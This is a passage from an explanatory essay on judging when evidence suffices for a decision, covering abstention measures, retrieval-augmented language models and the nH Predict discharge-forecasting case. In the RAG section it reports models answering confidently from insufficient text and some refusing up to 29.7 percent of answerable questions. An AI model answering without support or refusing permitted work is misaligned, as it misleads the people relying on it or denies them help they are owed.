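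The measure can also help to choose what to ask. Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck developed an algorithm that selects a small set of features to observe, such that observing the rest would probably not change the decision. However, checking the unknown facts one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) gives an example in which neither of two unknown facts could change the most probable answer alone, but both together do. A patient's fever and her living alone might combine this way if she could cope with either but not both.

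The number of such combinations makes the calculation slow. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts have more than a million possible combinations, and the problem is hard even compared with others in probabilistic reasoning. Chen, Choi and Darwiche's exact algorithm avoids trying every combination, and it handled some artificial networks with up to 100 variables.

The result also depends on the threshold, and *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies this relationship. If the insurer set its threshold at 0.6, the woman's same-decision probability would be 1, because the insurer would end her cover even if she had pneumonia. A high value can therefore come from a carelessly chosen threshold as well as from good evidence.

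The same-decision probability also doesn't measure how bad a reversed decision would have been. In the earlier example of Keynes's weight of evidence, the average was also 0.85, but one patient in ten had pneumonia, and those patients had only a 0.22 probability of going home on time. The same-decision probability there is 0.9, which looks safer than the 0.7 in this example. Yet with the costs above, an accurate test would save 0.29 there and 0.27 here, because it would change the decision less often but prevent a worse mistake each time. An insurer that skipped the test whenever the same-decision probability reached 0.9 would skip it in the earlier example, where it is more valuable.

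Somebody also has to supply the numbers. The 0.3 comes from a reference class, perhaps the patients on her ward this week, and a different class would give a different figure. Most importantly, somebody has to think of pneumonia and add it to the model, because the sum covers only the unknown facts that the model includes.

### Calibration

Designers usually defend a probability by showing that it is calibrated. They check whether about 85 percent of the patients who scored about 0.85 had gone home by day 17. They repeat the comparison at other scores and can average the differences between the predicted and observed rates.

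Calibration matters because the cost calculation gives the wrong threshold decision if a score of 0.85 really means 0.7. But a score can be right for a group and wrong for the smaller groups within it, as with the reoffending scores that Hu discusses. The woman's 0.85 is calibrated across all patients in her position, although the rate is 95 percent for those without pneumonia and 62 percent for those with it. Even a system that gives every patient the same score is calibrated if that score is the overall rate.

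An outbreak can also make the scores miscalibrated, even if the program hasn't changed. If half the patients had pneumonia, the true rate would fall to 0.785, just below the threshold, while the system's score stayed at 0.85. The insurer could recalibrate the scores using recent outcomes, but this takes time and doesn't work if the insurer's own decisions caused those outcomes.

### Conformal prediction

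Conformal prediction gives a range with a guarantee instead of a single number. It works with any prediction method, though a poor one will produce wide ranges.

Suppose the insurer sets aside 99 past patients whose records it did not use to build its system. It predicts the length of each patient's stay and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent guarantee, it takes the 90th error, say 12 days, and adds that number to and subtracts it from every new prediction. The woman's predicted stay of 17 days becomes a range of 5 to 29 days.

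The guarantee relies on the same kind of counting as Hüllermeier's credible sets but requires no similarity profile. If the woman comes from the same source as the 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are ordered together, and her true stay falls inside the range for at least 90 of those ranks.

For a yes-or-no question, the method returns a set that might contain "home by day 17", "stayed longer" or both, and the system can treat "both" as a signal to abstain. The guarantee is then easy to misread because it covers all patients, including those who receive both answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients receive both answers, which cannot be wrong. A 90 percent guarantee allows about 100 errors, all among the other 600 patients, so up to 17 percent of the answers that people act on could be wrong.

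The errors can also concentrate in one group. If the ranges are right for 95 percent of patients without pneumonia and 45 percent of those with it, and one patient in ten has it, the overall figure is still 90 percent. The insurer can fix this by keeping a separate list of errors for patients with pneumonia. The list needs at least nine entries for a 90 percent guarantee. With fewer, the range has to include every possible length of stay. The insurer also has to know who had pneumonia, so the problem of the missing field returns. This fix can't work for every conceivable group, because some groups contain almost no patients.

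As with credible sets, the guarantee no longer holds once an outbreak changes the population. A designer who knows how the population has changed can give more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones. This isn't possible if the change is an illness that nobody records, because the weights have to be based on recorded data.

### The price of abstaining

A system that abstains more often has a lower error rate on the cases it still answers, provided riskier patients get lower scores. Suppose 1,000 patients have calibrated scores: 300 score 0.95, 300 score 0.85, 200 score 0.70 and 200 score 0.40. The system recommends ending cover for patients who reach a minimum score and passes the rest to doctors.

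| Minimum score | Recommendations | Patients not ready to leave | Passed to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 700 |
| 0.85 | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 |
| 0.70 | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 |
| No minimum | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 0 |

Whether the top row is best also depends on the doctors' mistakes. If they are wrong about 10 percent of the patients they receive, a minimum of 0.95 leads to 85 mistakes in all and a minimum of 0.85 leads to 100. But if 700 patients are more than they can examine properly, and their error rate rises to 15 percent, the 0.95 minimum leads to 120 mistakes. The right minimum therefore depends on how many patients the doctors can examine properly, as well as on the scores.

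The effect of an abstention depends just as much on what happens to the patient while she waits. If the insurer keeps paying until a doctor has seen her, abstaining costs the insurer money, but if her cover lapses unless someone approves more days, abstaining has the same effect on her as recommending that her cover end.

Raising the minimum score also does not protect a patient whose score is high for a bad reason. A woman with unrecorded pneumonia and a score of 0.95 stays in the top row. A required field would stop her recommendation whatever her score, but every patient whose entry is blank would then need an examination.

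### Testing whether a system stops at the right time

Researchers can test a stopping rule on past cases where all the evidence eventually became available. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) does this for reviews of medical studies, where an algorithm can stop the search before reviewers have seen all the evidence. For 135 outcomes from reviews of diagnostic tests, it compares the decision at the stopping point with the decision supported by all the evidence. Decision agreement is the share of outcomes for which the two decisions match.

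The paper also measures appropriate stopping. An algorithm gets credit for stopping when it has enough information for a confident decision, and for continuing when it does not. This second measure matters because a system can match the fully informed decision by luck. In the pneumonia example, a system that never asks about the woman's lungs would match that decision for 70 percent of such patients, which is the same-decision probability. It would get no credit for appropriate stopping, even for the patients who turned out to be healthy.

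The insurer could run this test on patients whom doctors had examined thoroughly, by hiding some of the findings and checking whether the system requested them. Agreement with the full file would show only that the system is consistent with the record, which may itself be wrong, for example if it lists a premature discharge as a success.

These tests evaluate the algorithm but do not show whether professionals make better decisions with its warnings. Gates and colleagues suggest showing users a conflicting past case when confidence is low, so that they focus their attention where it is most likely to matter. Their experiment measured how well confidence scores tracked errors, but did not show anyone the warnings. The systematic-review measures compare decisions made with partial and full evidence, so they also cannot show how a reviewer would respond to a signal to stop.

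A trial with case managers would have to count mistakes both when the system gives a warning and when it doesn't. People who sometimes see a system abstain may reasonably conclude that it abstains whenever it should, and check its other recommendations less carefully. If the system has no field for pneumonia, its recommendation for the woman would come without a warning.

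## Testing whether retrieved text is sufficient evidence

A reader can see when pneumonia is missing from a list of fields. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model free text, which has no such list. If nobody wrote anything about the woman's lungs, the search still returns its usual number of passages, and the model can still write at length about her fracture, her age, how she walks and the past patients who resemble her.

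### How a model answers without the needed fact

A language model writes its answer by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. What it adds depends on the retrieved passages and on patterns it learned in training, and the finished sentence does not show which of the two supplied a fact.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory contained room 404, the room that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage explains that the error means a server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a typo in the address. The passage is on topic and shares several words with the question, but it doesn't name a laboratory. A model that receives only this passage may still answer "CERN" because the story was in its training data, or it may name a different laboratory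 just as fluently.

The model cannot have learned anything about this woman's lungs in training, but it may have learned that most patients with a hip fracture do not have pneumonia. A plausible-sounding guess would therefore be that she does not have it.

Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100 percent of questions when it had no retrieved text and 18.6 percent when it did. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure fell from 84.1 to 52 percent. Part of this fall is welcome, since many of the passages contained the answer, but the researchers suspect that the presence of any text raises a model's confidence.

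### Sufficiency belongs to the whole set

Joren and colleagues define sufficiency for a question Q and a context C, which is all the text retrieved for Q. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C.

A′ is "plausible" if it is the kind of answer the question asks for, even if it is false. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is therefore sufficient even if the story is a legend. People can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so it is usable on real questions. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A sufficient context must also resolve ambiguities. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

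In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) show that sufficiency is a property of a set of passages, using the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born.

| Passages retrieved | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| "Parasite" was directed by Bong Joon-ho | No |
| Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969 | No |
| Both of the above | Yes |
| "Parasite" was directed by Bong Joon-ho; "Parasite" won an award in 2019 | No |

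The passage with the birth year does not mention the film, so a search that scores passages one at a time could rank it below the passage about the award, which mentions the film. The birth year is useful only after another passage identifies the director.

The woman's file could contain a similar pair. Suppose the unit requires patients on a certain antibiotic to stay until they finish it, and a prescription shows that she started it yesterday. Together, the rule and the prescription establish that she cannot go home tomorrow. Neither is enough alone, because the rule doesn't show that she is taking the antibiotic and the prescription doesn't show that taking it requires her to stay.

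### Wrong answers from insufficient text

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the retrieved text for each of 115 questions was sufficient to answer it. The researchers chose hard examples, in which even the insufficient text often named the person or thing in the question. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task and told it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and work through them before choosing a label. Its labels matched the human ones 93 percent of the time. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer matched the human labels 81 percent of the time, and this check requires already knowing the answer.

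This automatic labeller let the researchers sort much larger sets of questions. In MuSiQue, a standard collection of questions that require several facts, the retrieved text was insufficient for 55.4 percent of questions. Anyone who compared models on MuSiQue without sorting the questions would have counted retrieval failures together with models' failures to use sufficient text.

The most quoted result is for Gemma, a fairly small open model from Google. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly with no retrieved text and 66.1 percent incorrectly with insufficient text. These percentages probably do not cover the same questions. In the breakdowns that Joren and colleagues publish, the figures without retrieval cover all the questions, while the figures for insufficient text cover only those for which the search did not retrieve enough information,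 and these may be harder. The increase is too large to dismiss, but the retrieved text may not have caused all of it.

The 115 questions with human labels give a more moderate picture. The text was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
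| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the five models when the text was sufficient, but it was wrong more than a third of the time when the text was insufficient. Although these models date from 2024 and 52 questions is a small sample, the result shows why a designer has to measure the two situations separately.

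On the larger collections, models answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of the cases where the text was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could succeed. For others, the model had learned the missing fact in training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against having a model abstain every time the text is insufficient. They combine the sufficiency label with the model's own rating of its confidence, and the model abstains when the combined score is low. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

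The advice suits questions about films and politicians, but not the question about the woman's lungs. Training could not teach a model the condition of her lungs, and a correct guess would only reflect how rare pneumonia is.

Training a model to say "I don't know" did not work well either. The researchers retrained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples. For 400 of these, the text was insufficient to answer the question, so they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8 to 2.2 percent after retraining, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent.

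### Checking the text before the model answers

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to abstain, and Chen and colleagues tested this on 12 open models. They told each one to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 questions with sufficient text and 300 without. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient text, and refused up to 29.7 percent of the questions with sufficient text.

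Model size made a fairly small difference. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 53.7 percent of the items with insufficient evidence, and the largest, with 32 billion, answered 48.7 percent. All 12 models are small by 2026 standards, so these results do not show how the strongest commercial models would behave.

Chen and colleagues propose to check the passages before any model writes an answer. Their program, RINSE, reads only the question and the passages and combines three signals:

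- Coverage. The program cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match for each piece in the passages. If the passages on *Parasite* mention no birth, the piece about being born has no good match.
- An answer in the text. A small reading model looks for a phrase that could answer the question and compares its score with the score for "no answer here". A passage can be on topic throughout and contain no such phrase.
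- The passages together. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question and the five best-ranked passages at once, without writing anything. The program checks whether the model's internal state looks more like those it produced for sufficient text in training or for insufficient text.

More passages tend to raise all three signals, so the program corrects for their number before adding the signals up:

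score = Σᵣ (hᵣ − cᵣ(n) − μᵣ) / σᵣ

Here hᵣ is the raw value of signal r, and cᵣ(n) is the correction for a set of n passages. The mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ come from the training data and put the three signals on the same scale, so each counts equally.

To test the score, the researchers paired similar items, one with sufficient text and one without. They counted how often the item with sufficient text scored higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over six collections, RINSE reached 0.837. GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model given instructions written by Joren and colleagues, reached 0.784.

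This measure favours a program that gives graded scores. GPT-6 Luna could only label each item sufficient or insufficient, and it gave both items the same label in 26 to 57 percent of pairs, depending on the collection. If 40 percent of all pairs had tied, a score of 0.784 would mean it ordered 97 percent of the rest correctly. Each tie is a mistake, since one of the two items must have the wrong label, but graded scores from the same model might have separated many of the tied pairs. On pairs of passage sets returned by ordinary search programs, RINSE and GPT-6 Luna scored almost the same, at 0.813 and 0.800.

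RINSE is fast, taking about 37 milliseconds per question. When Chen and colleagues used it as a gate in front of the 12 models, the average share of insufficient items that got an answer fell from 63.6 to 51.1 percent. The gate also blocked some supported answers, reducing the share of sufficient items that got an answer from 86.1 to 78.3 percent.

### Shortcuts in the tests

A program can score well on such a test without judging sufficiency. Researchers usually create insufficient items by altering items that pair a question with good passages, and the changes can leave traces that a program can use to recognize the altered items.

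Deleting a passage makes the set smaller, so a program could call every small set insufficient. In IIRC, one of the six collections, counting the passages scores 0.891. Swapping the needed passage for a random one keeps the number the same, but the new passage shares few words with the question. In HotpotQA, a program that looks only for the passage with the fewest important words from the question scores 0.941, above RINSE's 0.853. Pairing a passage with an unrelated question is even easier to detect from shared words. Counting them scores 0.993 on one collection, but only 0.573 when people have written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage.

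Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their test on pairs that matched on one such trace at a time.

| Collection | What the matched pairs share | RINSE, all pairs | RINSE, matched pairs | GPT-6 Luna, all pairs | GPT-6 Luna, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Lowest word coverage in any passage | 0.853 | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.709 |
| IIRC | Number of passages | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.774 |
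| MuSiQue | The answer's words appear on both sides | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.788 | 0.730 |
| NeoQA | Number of supporting passages | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.567 |

The scores in the matched columns better reflect what each program can do. RINSE loses its lead on IIRC when both programs have the same number of passages. It keeps a lead on the other three datasets, though no single check removes every trace.

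### Supported, refuted or insufficient

RINSE gives only one number, which doesn't show what is wrong with the passages. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) starts from a proposed answer and checks whether the passages support it, refute it or are insufficient to decide. The system answers only if they support it.

The system abstains both when the evidence refutes an answer and when the evidence is insufficient, but the two cases call for different next steps. Suppose the proposed answer is that the woman has no pneumonia. If an X-ray report shows an infection, it refutes that answer, and the doctor should treat her. If her file has no evidence either way, the doctor should examine her.

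SURE-RAG compares the answer with each passage separately and estimates the probability that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. It combines these estimates by passing several quantities to a simple statistical model, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and how much the passages disagree. Using only the highest support would be risky because one passage can look convincing while another step of the argument is missing, and using the average would be risky because neutral passages can outweigh one clear refutation.

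Qiu and colleagues tested SURE-RAG on 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA by removing facts, swapping in related passages or altering the answer. They measured macro-F1, which averages performance across the three labels and has a maximum of 1. The best version of SURE-RAG scored 0.9075, while GPT-4o scored 0.7284 on a sample of the examples. A program that used only word overlap scored 0.6101, and the researchers acknowledge that the examples contain some shortcuts. Their first attempt, which used scientific claims, contained so many shortcuts that a program that saw only the length of the text beat their method, and they kept this result in the paper as a warning.

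The ranking reversed on HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers that people or programs had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. GPT-4o scored 0.7389 at spotting bad answers, and SURE-RAG scored 0.3343. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different problems. A buyer could go further and conclude that a high score on damaged examples is weak evidence of how a checker will perform in actual use. Even on its own test, when SURE-RAG answered only the 30 percent of items it rated safest, 16 percent of those answers lacked support.

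### Deriving the answer or naming what is missing

In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, Zhang and Sun (2026) describe Certify, a program that breaks a question into single facts and records which facts together establish others. For example, to find out which of two films came out first, it needs both release dates. Certify searches for each fact separately, and a language model judges whether a passage states that fact, but not whether the passages as a whole are sufficient evidence.

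The remaining steps use logic. The program starts with a list of the facts it has found, applies every rule whose conditions those facts meet, and adds the conclusions to the list. It repeats this until nothing new appears. If the answer is on the list, the program gives it, along with the smallest set of passages that yields it. Otherwise it abstains and reports the missing facts.

For the woman, someone might write this rule:

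walks safely ∧ lungs clear ∧ has help at home → fit to go home

The sign ∧ means "and", so the rule requires every condition to be met. If the file records that she walks safely and has help at home, but not that her lungs are clear, the program cannot derive that she is fit to go. It would report "lungs clear" as the missing fact, so the case manager would know what to ask. A similarity score of 0.94 cannot identify the missing fact, because strong agreement on age and fracture can compensate for it in the score.

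Zhang and Sun prove that the decision is sound if the list of required facts is correct and the program has linked the right passages to them. Even then, the proof shows only that the text states everything the answer requires, so if the text is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. If the rule leaves out the lungs, the program will certify that the woman is fit to go home and list passages that support this.

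Zhang and Sun tested Certify on pairs of questions. For one question in each pair, the collection contained the deciding fact. For the other, they deleted the passage that stated it, then searched for and deleted any others that repeated it. The table compares results on two collections for Certify and Search-R1, a search program trained to keep looking until it can answer.

| System | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions it got right |
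|---|---|---|
| Certify | 8% and 8% | 66% and 28% |
| Search-R1 | 90% and 82% | 67% and 46% |
| Search-R1, answers kept only if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the text sufficient | 5% and 9% | 61% and 33% |

Certify's caution reduced its correct answers on the second collection, MuSiQue, where it got barely a quarter of the answerable questions right. The last row also shows that a strong model's overall judgment of sufficiency worked about as well as the derivation, but Certify also names the missing fact. Zhang and Sun could trace the deletion in 59 percent of Certify's abstentions on unanswerable questions. In those cases, Certify named the deleted fact 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent for a random choice among the required facts.

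### Failures of search and failures of judgment

A verdict of "insufficient" can be wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed the evidence for 293 factual claims from the search to the final verdict. A language model with 9 billion parameters judged each claim as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. Fixed rules then checked the verdict, for example by rejecting "supported" if the model had not marked any passage as supporting.

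The researchers first made the search easy by using small collections that contained the evidence. One search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the rules overturned it.

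One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the claim as false, but its verdict was "supported". The rules then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. Someone who saw only that result would have looked for more evidence, even though the retrieved sentence was enough to refute the claim.

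Programs that generated follow-up questions or selected their own search tools made two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy. When the researchers replaced the small collections with the full ones, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of these programs recovered the loss. Difficult searches therefore cause errors that more searching does not reliably fix.

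Pavlíček and colleagues used one small model for most of the study and relied on the original annotators to judge when evidence was complete. But ten other models, given fixed sets of passages, also abstained or had verdicts overturned, so the pattern is not unique to that model.

The insurer's system might report that it has too little information about the woman's lungs for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

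- Nobody examined her, or nobody wrote down the result. Someone has to examine her, and no search will help.
- A nurse recorded abnormal breathing, but the search missed the line. The insurer has to improve the search or have someone read the whole file.
- The line reached the model, which misread it, or a rule overturned its verdict. Further searching and a second examination would both leave the fault in place.

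Keeping a copy of the passages that the model received would let the insurer tell these apart.

### When most of the text is about other people

These studies use questions about films, news and public claims, and the retrieved passages are about the subject of the question. A system that decides from past cases works mostly from text about people other than the one whose case it is deciding.

Suppose the question is when the woman can go home. The search returns the full records of patient A and several similar patients, plus one line from her own admission. The past records mention a hip fracture, weak walking and going home, so they cover every part of the question. They also contain "day 17", which looks like an answer. Two of RINSE's three signals could therefore be high even though the retrieved text contains almost nothing about her. The third signal comes from a language model that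 reads only the five top-ranked passages, which may not include the line about her. Nobody has tested RINSE on such a file, but its design gives little reason to expect a warning.

Zhang and Sun's system had a similar problem. Most of its false links connected a required fact to a passage about the wrong subject, often one with a similar name. They added a check that the passage's title names the right subject. If it doesn't, a model must confirm the match. On one collection, this cut the share of unanswerable questions that Certify answered from 20.6 to 8.2 percent. The equivalent mistake in a hospital would be to treat the clear X-ray in A's record as the woman's. A program can prevent most such mistakes by checking the patient number on each document.

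The insurer could also change the question it asks. A program can answer "When can she go home?" from other people's stays. If the insurer instead asks "Does she have pneumonia now?" and lets the program use only her own record, it will be obvious when the record has no answer. The program can use past cases again once the facts about her are established. The word "now" matters because a negative test from the day of her admission may contain all the relevant words but does not show how she is on day 16.

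Her file may still be long, and length makes the check harder. When Chen and colleagues added 20 unrelated passages to both sides of each pair, RINSE's score on IIRC fell from 0.925 to 0.790.

The best evidence on private facts comes from NeoQA, whose questions are about invented news events that cannot have appeared in any model's training data. Four methods that judge the evidence from a model's written answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, hardly better than guessing, because the model stayed confident in answers that the text did not support. RINSE scored 0.773, or 0.644 on the matched pairs. Like invented news, a patient's notes will not have appeared in the training data, so an insurer should not rely on how confident the model sounds about that patient.

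### Removing a fact from a file

None of these studies removed a fact from a patient's record or a legal file to see what a model would do, so their results cannot show how often a model would ask for a missing X-ray, abstain, or set a discharge date anyway. Researchers could use the studies' methods to build a test that measures this.

The tester would take complete files and make a second version of each without the finding about the lungs. Deleting the line would shorten the file, so it is better to replace it with a line of similar length about something else. The tester must also remove every other trace of the finding, as Zhang and Sun did with repeated facts. A prescription for antibiotics, for example, would reveal the pneumonia. Similarly, a tester who removes the confidentiality agreements from a file about a stolen recipe must also remove the letters that mention them.

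The result also depends on what information the tester removes. Atanasova and colleagues, cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, removed information from evidence and found that models detected some kinds of gap more readily than others. A test that removed only X-ray reports could miss a model's failure to detect an absent medication list.

The score has to record what the model did as well as whether its decision was right, because a model can match the right decision by luck, as with the stopping rules for systematic reviews. For instance, it could assume clear lungs in every altered file. A model that asks for more information about every file would look perfect on the altered ones, so the test must also include the complete files, where asking again about the lungs counts as a mistake. A request for "further clinical information" should score lower than a request for a chest examination,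 because a busy doctor could answer the vaguer request with another copy of the same notes.

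## Rehabilitation stays predicted from past patients in US health insurance

The invented insurer's system in the rehabilitation example resembles nH Predict, a real program that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. These nursing homes provide daily nursing or therapy, usually after a hospital stay. naviHealth, which runs nH Predict, manages such stays for Medicare Advantage insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Humana. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

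Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from a 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the health news site STAT, which drew on internal documents, court records and interviews with former employees. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page carries their articles. Outsiders have learned more from *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that the families of two patients filed in November 2023.

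### What staff enter and what comes back

A case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers a series of questions. Ross and Herman's examples include how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether he can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The program also uses his age and living situation. It compares him with similar people in a database of about six million past patients and, within minutes, estimates his length of stay. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, the estimate was 17 days.

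UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the program's other forecasts, including how much function the patient may regain, how much therapy he will have, his risk of returning to hospital, and where similar patients went when they left.

Outsiders do not know how the program compares patients. It might retrieve a few close matches or fit a statistical model to all six million patients. Outsiders also cannot check which features count most, or how closely the nearest past patients resemble an unusual patient. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members and includes their location and "social vulnerability", but declined to say more about its sources. In 2023 the company could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the accuracy of its predicted discharge dates.

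Staff enter a patient's other illnesses, so the program takes some account of them, but critics object that it cannot anticipate new ones. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told Ross and Herman that patients' conditions often change suddenly and that nobody can know at admission what will happen later. Amber Lynch, a former naviHealth case manager, asked what would happen if a patient had caught pneumonia in hospital. Nearly the same fact is missing from the invented woman's file.

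The forecast can also conflict with a doctor's treatment plan. LeadingAge, a trade group for nursing homes and similar providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whom the program expected to leave after 13.2 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, so the prescription was a strong reason to doubt the forecast. Another patient, Dolores Millam, had broken her leg, and her doctor had told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The program predicted a stay of 15 days. It either did not use these instructions or gave them too little weight.

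Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, criticises the choice to predict length of stay. Length of stay depends on patients' health, but also on whether they have family to help them, can get around their homes and can afford to stay. The program may therefore learn when people left rather than when they were fit to leave, as with the invented insurer's stored discharge dates.

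### What the company admits and denies

The table compares the company's account, from its court filing and statements to STAT, with Ross and Herman's reporting and the allegations in the families' *Class Action Complaint* (2023).

| Question | The company's account | Evidence or allegations against it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the forecast for? | It helps patients, families and staff plan for discharge | Former employees say it became a target date |
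| Does it affect when staff review a case? | It helps care coordinators set review dates, but they decide | Former employees say they had to time reviews so that patients left on the forecast date |
| Who ends cover? | Only physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast | The families allege that the program replaced physicians' judgment; former employees say physicians deferred to it |
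| Does anyone outside see the results? | Staff routinely share the findings, if not the report itself | A lawyer for patients says she often finds the report only after filing a complaint |

Both sides agree that the program estimates length of stay, and the company acknowledges that the estimate influences when a review happens. They disagree about whether it influences the review's result. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later in the case.

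The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine, is hard to reconcile with the company's account. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She was in severe pain and could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed the cost of more than three weeks of care.

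Walter's file shows that a physician can make the final decision and still use the forecast as a reason. It does not disprove what UnitedHealth says about its own members, because her stay was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and another company insured her.

### How a forecast becomes a deadline

Even if the company is right that only physicians deny care, the forecast could still largely determine when patients leave. It helps set the date on which someone reviews whether a patient should stay. The care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, then either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. Coordinators cannot deny coverage, but their employer can penalize them for approving more days.

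According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 percent of the forecast. In 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients forecast to stay a total of 100 days could stay no more than 101.

A case manager with 27 patients, the number on one employee's list, would have a forecast total of 459 days if each patient were expected to stay 17 days. The 2022 target would have allowed almost 14 extra days, about enough for one patient to stay two more weeks. The 2023 target would have allowed fewer than five, so if one patient needed two more weeks, the other patients' stays would have to be shortened by a combined total of more than nine days.

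The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient who went back to hospital on day 3 would count as 14 days under the forecast, offsetting another patient's extra two weeks. One patient's relapse could therefore help the case manager meet the target.

A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons if someone missed it. Former case managers said missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal. Lynch said naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and failing to meet goals that included this one. Three former case managers are too few to show how every supervisor behaved, but the documents confirm that the target existed.

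Insurers had a legitimate reason to look closely at long stays, because nursing homes had for decades profited by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for care that patients did not need. One former coordinator supported using the program because most people want to go home and face a lower risk of infection there. A forecast can help if it prompts someone to ask why a patient is still in the facility, but it does harm if staff have to make the patient's stay fit the forecast.

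A training document shows how the forecast could shift the burden of proof. If a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers were to reply that the projection came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is reasonable, but the nurse could not answer it properly without seeing the similar patients, the way a lawyer can read a precedent before arguing that a case differs from it.

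naviHealth's training material also told staff to discuss the predicted date with patients on the first visit and again a day or two before a denial. This is consistent with both accounts of secrecy in the table. Patients could know the date without knowing which facts had produced it, and so could not point out what was missing.

### The "90% error rate"

The families allege that UnitedHealth knows its model "has a 90% error rate". They base this on an unproven belief that appeals reverse more than 90 percent of denials. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, so the 90 percent figure applies only to denials that policyholders challenged.

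The complaint's 0.2 percent figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people under 65, rather than Medicare Advantage plans. In Medicare Advantage, patients and providers appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

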